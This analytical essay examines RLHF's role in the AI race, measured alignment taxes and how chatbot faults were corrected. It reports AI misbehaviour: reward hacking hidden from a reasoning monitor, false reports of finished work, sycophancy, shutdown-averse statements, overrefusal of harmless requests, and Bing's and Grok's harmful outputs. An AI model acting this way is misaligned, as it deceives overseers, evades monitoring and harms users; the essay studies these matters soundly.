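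Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded for other reasons. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy for anyone to try, and the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out, so it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would give enormous effects to dozens of other events, such as Google's early decision not to build much larger language models, and that together these would explain far more variation in investment than there was.

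Habryka based his estimate on total AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that the success of particular products explained about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of this to have added $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product in years. Another reader thought the total was inflated and guessed that the major companies together would invest closer to $50 billion. Christiano hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. On that definition, $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%, and Christiano was probably happy to agree.

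They still disagreed about how much sooner the money would bring powerful AI. Christiano estimated that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was 1–4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He expected this money to go more directly into building AGI, with perhaps three to five times the effect of other AI investment, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He was even more worried that it had drawn in more competitors. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the existing leaders, and thought their involvement would make AI harder to regulate.

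Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his figures imply at least 4–8 weeks for RLHF. If there was an even chance that someone else would have had an equally good method ready in time, the expected effect of the safety researchers' work falls to 2–4 weeks. Christiano's "few days" covered only his own contribution, so the two men's estimates were closer than their tone suggested.

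### Would supervised training have been enough?

Habryka thought his main disagreement with Christiano was probably about whether supervised training on good conversations would have produced much the same product without RLHF. Christiano believed it would. He compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had learned by imitating good answers, with text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. In tests he had seen, text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. A reader of the exchange who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year had found a bigger improvement from the raw GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. But OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on a newer underlying model, so that improvement didn't come from supervised training alone.

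Some of the readers also disagreed about what counts as RLHF. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 partly on model answers that people had rated highly, and one reader considered this a form of reinforcement learning. If so, the supposed alternative to RLHF already used a good deal of it, and the small gap between the two models doesn't show that a company could have managed without human feedback.

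Habryka thought supervised training would have been much more laborious and would have given OpenAI less control, especially over controversial remarks, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano instead blamed the earlier chatbots' much weaker underlying models. Another reader suggested that the two kinds of training might produce similarly good answers but differ more in how often they produce terrible ones. If so, a company might be willing to release a chatbot trained one way but not the other, even if the two differed only modestly on ordinary tests.

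In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had mattered a lot. A reader who disagreed blamed poor supervised training. This reader said that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA had not used RLHF either, yet did not repeat themselves the way Bing did. Habryka was sceptical and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Bing with supervised training alone, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

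Bing is weak evidence for either side. Outsiders could only guess how it was trained, and its access to web search gave hostile users an extra way to manipulate it. If it was trained with supervised learning instead of RLHF, as they guessed, then a large company with access to OpenAI's technology did supervised training badly. That would suggest that supervised training took skill, but not that it couldn't work.

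Better evidence comes from MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023). In it, Liam Fedus of OpenAI explained that the team built ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT and trained it in a similar way. They also added conversational data, which helped a great deal. So RLHF wasn't the only important change after GPT-3.

Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools for customising models. Schulman thought one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, because a model has trouble imitating even excellent human writing perfectly. Without reinforcement learning, developers would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers. He thought this could have got "pretty close" but would have been "non-trivial".

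Schulman's answer supports Christiano on whether an alternative existed and Habryka on how hard it would have been. He didn't estimate how long the alternative would have taken to develop, which matters most for replaceability. If a rival could have developed it in three months, RLHF research barely affected the commercial race, but if it would have taken two years, Habryka's figures look more plausible.

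Christiano had also named Schulman's team as people who would have done RLHF, or something equally good, without the earlier safety work. Schulman told Patel that he and his team did turn to language models after GPT-3. Habryka wasn't impressed by this example because he thought Schulman cared about safety too and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up sales.

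### The replaceability dilemma

Another reader presented Christiano with a dilemma: his work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and it did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have.

Christiano rejected both halves of the reader's argument. He replied that doing something sooner or differently matters even if it is bound to happen, and that most work in science and engineering matters mainly in this way. By the reader's reasoning, he argued, scaling up language models would have had no effect on the arrival of AGI either, since somebody would eventually have done it for other purposes. He added that if nobody else would have developed RLHF, its harm would still have to be weighed against its benefits.

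An invented example shows why he was right about the logic. Suppose each year that research brings RLHF forward adds 5 units of safety benefit and 2 units of commercial harm. If somebody else would have developed it a year later, the research is worth 3 units. If they would have developed it a month later, it is worth 0.25, and if ten years later, 30. If the harm is instead 6 units a year, the research does net harm in all three cases. Replaceability changes the size of the effect but not whether it is good or bad, as long as the benefit and the harm are equally replaceable.

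Companies had a commercial reason to develop RLHF but less reason to study how it might fail with more powerful systems, so the harm may have been more likely than the benefit to happen without the early work. That supports Christiano's argument, but his concession about model size weakens it. If most of the follow-up research couldn't begin until larger models existed, the head start brought the commercial effects forward without bringing forward much of the safety research. A funder therefore needs separate estimates of how soon other people would have produced the harm and the benefit.

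The same reader compared some of the follow-up research to experiments that make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano wanted researchers to create small examples of the failures he feared, such as a weak AI that behaves well until it can overpower a weak overseer. He didn't think such a system could do any damage outside the laboratory. He accepted that scientists tend to underestimate the risks of research that is dangerous, partly because the least worried people choose to do it. He thought outside oversight of that research was reasonable.

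### Does RLHF hide faults?

RLHF rewards answers that look good to the people rating them, including some that aren't good, so critics worry that it removes the visible signs of misalignment but not the cause. That would make the problem harder to study, and companies might feel safe enough not to look for a deeper solution.

Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. They can also create the problem deliberately by using RLHF with raters who are easy to fool, then have better-informed people check the answers. He thought it was unrealistic to hope that visible faults would force companies to find deep solutions. He expected that without RLHF, companies would try "a thousand other hacks" first, and that these would fix most of the faults that RLHF can fix.

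His reply is stronger for researchers than for everyone else. A lab can keep a copy of its model without RLHF to study, but its customers normally see only the version trained with it. The reply about other hacks also depends on who was right in the earlier disagreement about supervised training. If Habryka was right that the alternatives were much worse, then without RLHF, faults would have stayed visible in products for longer, and companies would have had more reason to look for the cause.

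Some readers suspected that RLHF made models more dangerous as well as harder to interpret. They pointed to an Anthropic study in which models trained with RLHF expressed a desire not to be shut down. Another reader noted that sufficiently large models expressed a similar desire without RLHF. Christiano doubted that RLHF was less safe than imitation at the same level of usefulness, but he was uncertain and thought the question needed experiments. In any case, he thought it unrealistic to hope that nobody would think of using RLHF.

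Even people who worked on RLHF expected it to stop working at some point. Leike, who took over Christiano's team in 2021, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he didn't think the method would scale. Critics and defenders agreed about its limits, so their dispute was over whether putting it into products would help people deal with those limits in time.

### Later judgements and the missing comparison

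Christiano discussed the question again with Patel in October 2023, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He called RLHF "mostly a case of acceleration", since he had pretty much expected it to happen at some point. He also said that some degree of alignment makes AI "much more usable". This fits poorly with his claim in January that RLHF wasn't very important to profits, although he expected at the time that its importance would grow.

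Christiano guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done more harm than good, considering only its effect on the speed of AI development. He thought it was much less harmful than speeding up AI in general, because it had also led governments to start preparing. He also expected some of the speed-up to be offset later, estimating that if AI development slowed by a year now, faster progress later would cancel about half to two-thirds of the delay. He still thought that alignment research reduced the risk of an AI takeover enough to be worth the acceleration.

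That judgement depends on takeover being the main danger. Christiano granted that someone who thinks AI is bad on balance for other reasons, such as its usefulness to authoritarian governments, could reasonably conclude that alignment research does harm. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, similarly argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not anyone loses control of it, and that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. On this view, RLHF could have done harm even if it had worked perfectly.

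Nobody can rerun the years from 2017 to 2022 without RLHF to see who was right. ChatGPT combined a better underlying model, human feedback, conversational data and a free website open to anyone, and the public reacted to all of them at once. Other labs don't provide a clean comparison either. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams that had formed independently of Christiano, but Irving had moved to DeepMind, Anthropic had hired heavily from OpenAI, and every lab that started after November 2022 had seen ChatGPT succeed. Christiano thought he and Habryka also disagreed about technology in general, with Habryka giving more weight to chance and less to underlying conditions than he did.

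The benefits are even harder to estimate than the acceleration. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* points out that most of the ways such research could advance alignment haven't happened yet, so people can argue for almost any conclusion and will be tempted to choose the one that justifies their own work. Christiano and Habryka could use investment figures and user numbers to argue about the acceleration, but they had nothing comparable for the chance that a future alignment method will build on RLHF and prevent a catastrophe.

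## Measurements of what alignment methods cost

Christiano and Habryka could only guess how the commercial race would have gone without RLHF. Researchers can more easily measure how much a method reduces performance, because they can test a model with and without it. The difficulty is choosing the right baseline for the comparison.

### Following instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared InstructGPT with the raw GPT-3 models underneath it. Plain RLHF made the models worse at reading comprehension, at picking sensible endings for short passages (a test called HellaSwag) and at translating French into English. To repair this, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model on ordinary text during RLHF. In simplified form, the training then maximised

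reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

When γ is zero, the third term drops out and the objective is plain RLHF. Adding the term reduced every drop in benchmark scores. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed somewhat below it on reading comprehension and translation. Raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores.

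The people rating the answers saw no such tax. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A model's computation per word is roughly proportional to its size, so the smaller model did better with less than 1% of the computation. Leike's unit for the tax is the extra computation needed to match the unaligned model, which here is about −99%. This figure applies only to raters' preferences and would probably not hold on a test of factual knowledge.

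The two results differ because they cover different tasks. Ouyang and colleagues classified about 57% of customers' requests as open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18% as the classification and question answering that public benchmarks tend to test. OpenAI's customers therefore had little reason to care about most of the benchmark losses.

The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model also took little computing power, at 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Leike's guess of 5–20% is much higher because it covers the whole development cost, including staff, raters and other expenses.

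But OpenAI trained InstructGPT to put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. So its negative alignment tax doesn't include the tax from teaching a model to refuse harmful requests.

### Adding harmlessness

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early Anthropic study, found that modest alignment measures didn't reduce the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then found that using RLHF to make Anthropic's models helpful and harmless reduced the performance of small models but maintained or improved that of large ones. With no worked examples in the prompt, the two largest models did better than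 the same models without RLHF on every general test except TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the programming of models already specialised in code.

The pattern by model size may partly reflect how Bai and colleagues ran their experiments. They collected human feedback using the 52-billion-parameter model, so the training data suited large models best. They also listed the options explicitly in multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. The direction of the effect differed between companies, too. Anthropic's large models improved on HellaSwag with RLHF alone, while OpenAI's got worse until Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training.

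Bai and colleagues also trained models to be helpful only. Compared with this second baseline, models trained to be harmless as well were less helpful. A reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness judgements, and the reverse was also true. An early version of the assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This was partly because raters had picked the more harmful of two answers during data collection, so the model learned what to avoid but never saw a good way to handle a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

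The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was milder in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4%, but the largest one's fell by only 1.5%. Accuracy here means how well the model predicts raters' choices, so these drops don't convert directly into lost customers.

### The "safety tax" on reasoning

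A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They used two sets of 1,000 examples: DirectRefusal, which gives each request a short stock thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which includes long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how many of 1,000 harmful prompts got a harmful answer.

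| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9 points, more than the reasoning training had added. The SafeChain version is still 15.6 points more accurate than the model was before reasoning training, but it is also nearly twice as likely to give a harmful answer.

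Nearly half of the 7.1-point drop in the average comes from three questions. One of the three tests, the AIME24 mathematics competition, has only 30 questions but makes up a third of the average, and SafeChain reduced the model's score on it from 12 correct answers to 9.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, using only the science test. Training on SafeChain lowered one model's accuracy by one point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suggest that the loss was small because the SafeChain examples came from a related model and so resembled this model's own reasoning. The other model lost 8 points of accuracy with no gain in safety, as its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

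Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable, but their results don't support so strong a claim. Their safety training consisted of five passes over refusals and took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. It didn't mix in ordinary reasoning problems, although a similar mixture had repaired most of InstructGPT's losses. They have shown that crude safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning ability. They also define harm broadly. One request that the model was supposed to refuse asked for a Spanish swear word, and many users would consider that refusal a further drawback.

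Other researchers have looked for ways to make reasoning models safe with less harm to their reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parts of the model most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, which is hard to reconcile with DirectRefusal's results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging models was the best of several remedies for the loss caused by ordinary RLHF, though a slight loss remained.

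### How a safety filter became cheap

The best-documented reduction in an alignment tax comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter out help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype that no company could have sold, because it refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.74%. A narrower version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%.

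Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then compared that older design with three new ones in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Computing here means the computing that the filter adds, as a percentage of what the older design adds.

| Design | Computing | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads requests and answers together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
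| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first change made the filter harder to bypass but raised its cost by half. In the next design, a small model checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. This cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, but a newer model and more efficient software accounted for a factor of three, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for the two-stage design.

The final system replaced the small model with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the chatbot's own internal numbers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized model takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), against about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe forwarded 5.5% of traffic, and the cost fell by another factor of eight. If the older design added 23.7% to the cost of running a chatbot, a system costing 3.5% as much would add about 0.8%, which fits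 Anthropic's rough figure of 1%.

The fall in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's figure of 87% makes it look. That figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase in the earlier study, which was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The final figure also comes from a "shadow" test, in which a filter typically classifies real traffic without blocking any of it.

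The filter's computing overhead still fell by a factor of about 28 in a year, which should make other companies much more willing to adopt such filters. But the history gives some support to both sides of the argument over whether industry would do this work anyway. Anthropic developed the first version under its own safety policy, when the filter was expensive and would win few customers. Once it was running filters on real traffic, it had a commercial reason to make them cheaper, and an outside funder could probably have added little at that stage.

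### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A developer can also have a second model read a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, while OpenAI was training an advanced model on coding tasks. The model had found two general ways to pass tests without doing the work. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of these cases, while one that saw only its actions and answers caught 60%.

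Baker and colleagues tried penalising a less advanced model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. At first the model became more capable and cheated no more than before. With further training, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. They conclude that developers may have to avoid penalising the reasoning and accept a "monitorability tax" in the form of a slightly weaker or more expensive model.

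OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) estimated one form of this tax. Its researchers trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much initial training computation as the smallest, and let each think for different lengths of time. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, explain the score they used:

monitorability = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

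A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores about 0.86, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

OpenAI found that a small model that thinks for longer can match the capability of a large model that thinks briefly, and that a monitor can read the small model more easily. The small model uses more computation to do this, and it is slightly less capable than the large model given the same amount. A developer could therefore describe the same choice as a tax on computation or as a tax on capability. OpenAI trained each model only once, tested mainly the kinds of task it had trained them on, and didn't count the extra time that users would have to wait.

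Developers seem to get some monitorability without giving anything up. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found that models became easier to monitor during ordinary training on problems with checkable answers. But letting models use longer contexts in training sometimes improved performance and made this gain smaller. A developer who wants the best score may therefore lose some monitorability without intending to.

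### What the sign depends on

In a hypothetical example, a raw model handles 40 of 100 customer requests well, the same model trained only to be helpful handles 80, and the released version, which is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, handles 77. Alignment has a negative tax of 37 requests relative to the raw model, but the safety training has a positive tax of 3 relative to the helpful-only model. Customers will see no tax if the best competitor handles 70, but some may leave if it handles 79.

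These comparisons are all correct, but they are useful for different questions. The raw model is the right baseline for asking whether a company has any reason to do RLHF. Hardly any company would consider selling a raw model now, so the useful baseline for a new safety method is the developer's best product without that method. The comparison with a competitor's product helps show how large an alignment tax the developer can accept.

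Some definitions of the tax rule out a negative value, however much the model improves. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for reasoning models, defines the tax as the loss of reasoning performance from before safety training, and counts any gain as zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines the safety tax as something that safety training will "inevitably" cause.

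A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for one group of users. If a filter refuses 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, most customers will never notice. But if chemists make 0.1% of the requests and receive all the refusals, the filter refuses half of their requests. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

Biologists may have a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%, although they refused similar shares of the toxins (83% and 76%). The study had no version of either model without safeguards to compare with, so these figures don't strictly measure an alignment tax. But the difference between the models suggests that Sonnet 5 didn't need to refuse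 so many harmless sequences to refuse most of the toxins.

Alignment could also reduce performance more in some languages than in others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures the loss in each language by comparing an aligned model's answers with those of an unaligned model in the same language, so that a model's general weakness in, say, Swahili isn't mistaken for an effect of alignment. Companies will probably fix losses that affect their best-paying customers first, and may leave those that affect small groups in place for years.

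### What the experiments leave out

Most of these figures cover only what it takes to run a finished method. Anthropic's 1% figure excludes the work of the 29 people credited on Cunningham and colleagues' paper and the estimated 1,736 hours that testers spent attacking the final system. Anthropic had already paid $95,000 in rewards to testers of the prototype. A frontier lab can spread such costs over far more conversations than a small company can.

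A method can also interfere with a company's other engineering. OpenAI aims not to put strong training pressure on its models' written reasoning. Even this policy of leaving something alone takes work, because every training run has to be checked to keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI had let graders see it in some training runs, and that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake with several models. No benchmark measures how much work these checks take.

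Most importantly, these measurements don't show whether the methods work on faults nobody can see. Huang and colleagues used an automatic moderation model to judge answers, so a model with dangerous aims and polite answers would have scored as safe. Guan and colleagues needed tasks where they already knew whether the model had misbehaved. Even then, when OpenAI's researchers gave models broken tools, some falsely reported that they had finished the job, and their reasoning showed no sign of the lie. Guan and colleagues think a lie this simple may not require written planning.

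A hidden fault can even make an alignment tax look negative. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the model was still cheating, but a developer who relied on the monitor could have seen a more capable model that appeared to cheat less, and concluded that the training improved both safety and performance.

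## Public backlash and the correction of visible faults

If markets correct misbehaviour in AI systems, the effect should be easiest to see in chatbots, because millions of people use them and can complain in public. Several have misbehaved badly enough to test this. It matters to funders who forced each correction, as well as how long it took, because customers, journalists, regulators and courts don't all object to the same faults.

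### Bing's hostile replies

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. The chatbot soon made threatening comments to some of them and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft reported in a post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, that 71% of users had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs up. The company had seen problems in conversations of 15 or more questions, but thought most people would never run into them.

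Two days after that post, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each and 50 a day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, the chatbot also began refusing personal questions, including "How are you?". The correction came ten days after launch and disrupted little use, since by Microsoft's own figures the vast majority of users found their answers within five questions. But it was the kind of surface fix that Rohin Shah's critics expected, because limiting the length of conversations keeps people out of the ones where the fault appears without changing the model.

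Users then pressed Microsoft to loosen the limit. Four days later Microsoft raised it to six questions, explaining that many people wanted longer chats back. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported that the limit had reached 30 by June, twice the length at which the trouble had started. By then Microsoft had presumably found another way to control the chatbot or decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

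Ten days also understates how long Microsoft took, because it had received warnings months before. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found a post on Microsoft's own forum from a tester in India whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what the complaints were about. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) dates the earliest complaints to November 2022. Yet Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said after the launch that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", though he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

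Users complained for about three months with no visible result. Microsoft acted within days once journalists encountered the same behaviour, so it's hard to credit customers with the correction.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. Users immediately complained that it praised everything they wrote. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

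OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later described the training in more detail. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

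In the second account, OpenAI also admitted that some of its expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version while everyone else kept the old one. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it. OpenAI chose to trust the users who had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

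Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give more detail on that choice, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the new version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. The market research therefore supported the version with the fault, and the objections came from a few employees relying on their own judgement.

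Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own tests but added them to its release process only after the rollback. A leading company therefore went about three years without routinely using a kind of test that a competitor already had, even though the fault was well known and the test would have saved it from embarrassment. This somewhat supports the view that industry can overlook safety work that is in its own commercial interest.

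The rollback also removed less of the sycophancy than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Losing them would have been an alignment tax, and OpenAI accepted some flattery to avoid it.

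OpenAI made a more thorough correction with GPT-5 in August. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new default model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had taken about four days to remove the worst version and more than three months to deal with the milder one.

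### The revolt over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reports that Altman promised the next day to bring the old model back for subscribers, and that every paying user could choose it again by 12 August. Customers wanted the more flattering model and got it back within five days.

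The title of Ticong (2025), *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, suggests that money was at stake. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression and missed its warmth. Platformer also describes users who were annoyed because OpenAI had broken their working routines and because they suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. The backlash therefore doesn't show how many people wanted flattery and how many wanted warmth, familiarity or some warning of the change. Experiments on user preferences are better at separating these motives.

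OpenAI soon made GPT-5 friendlier, with more phrases like "good question". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company's internal tests found no increase in flattery. But the commercial pressure continued. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the goals he linked to included a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year.

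In a LessWrong comment, Newgas (*Adam Newgas's Shortform*) suggested that OpenAI could learn either that sycophancy is frightening and worth great effort to avoid, or that much of a model's popularity depends on it. OpenAI's later behaviour partly fits both lessons. It permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI (2026) also noted that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had by then "directly shaped" the personality of two newer models.

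The 0.1% probably understates how much people liked the old model, since only paying users could select it and it was no longer the default. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. They protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. A company can evidently resist customers who want a worse-aligned model once they are few enough and it can offer them something similar.

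### Grok's two scandals

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X, so its faults are unusually easy to see. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code around the chatbot. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The faulty code was active for 16 hours, according to xAI's statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI deleted posts and temporarily had Grok reply with images instead of text, as PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) reported. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, condemned the posts, and the press covered them widely.

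No company could leave a fault like that in place for long, but it isn't clear whether xAI fixed the underlying cause. xAI said the problem was independent of the underlying language model and blamed outdated code that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes Musk as writing that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model. If Musk was right, removing the code took away only the trigger and left the underlying problem in the model.

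The second scandal lasted much longer. Grok's image tools let people make sexualised pictures of real women and children from requests such as "put her in a bikini". Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) cites researchers' claim that users were producing up to 6,700 undressed images an hour. The law firm also notes that competing tools from OpenAI and Google had safeguards against this, while Grok's apparently did not. Platformer had already linked to a report in August 2025 that xAI had made it trivial to create deepfake nudes of celebrities.

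Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X about the pictures on 5 January 2026. X first restricted the image tool to paying subscribers. The prime minister's office complained that this merely turned unlawful images into "a premium service", as The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* reported. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X announced tighter restrictions hours after California's attorney general began an investigation, according to Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content*. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the new measures on 15 January but kept its investigation open, and was still publishing updates on it in October.

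Governments deserve most of the credit for that correction. Most of the victims were not users of the tool, and its users were getting what they had asked for. In that sense Grok was aligned with its users, but it lacked a safeguard for everyone else, and customers had no reason to demand one. X's first response even suggests that the company thought some customers would pay for the tool.

### Courts arrive later

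Lawsuits can address harm that neither the press nor other customers will see. Adam Raine, a California teenager, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which had sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model, using advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

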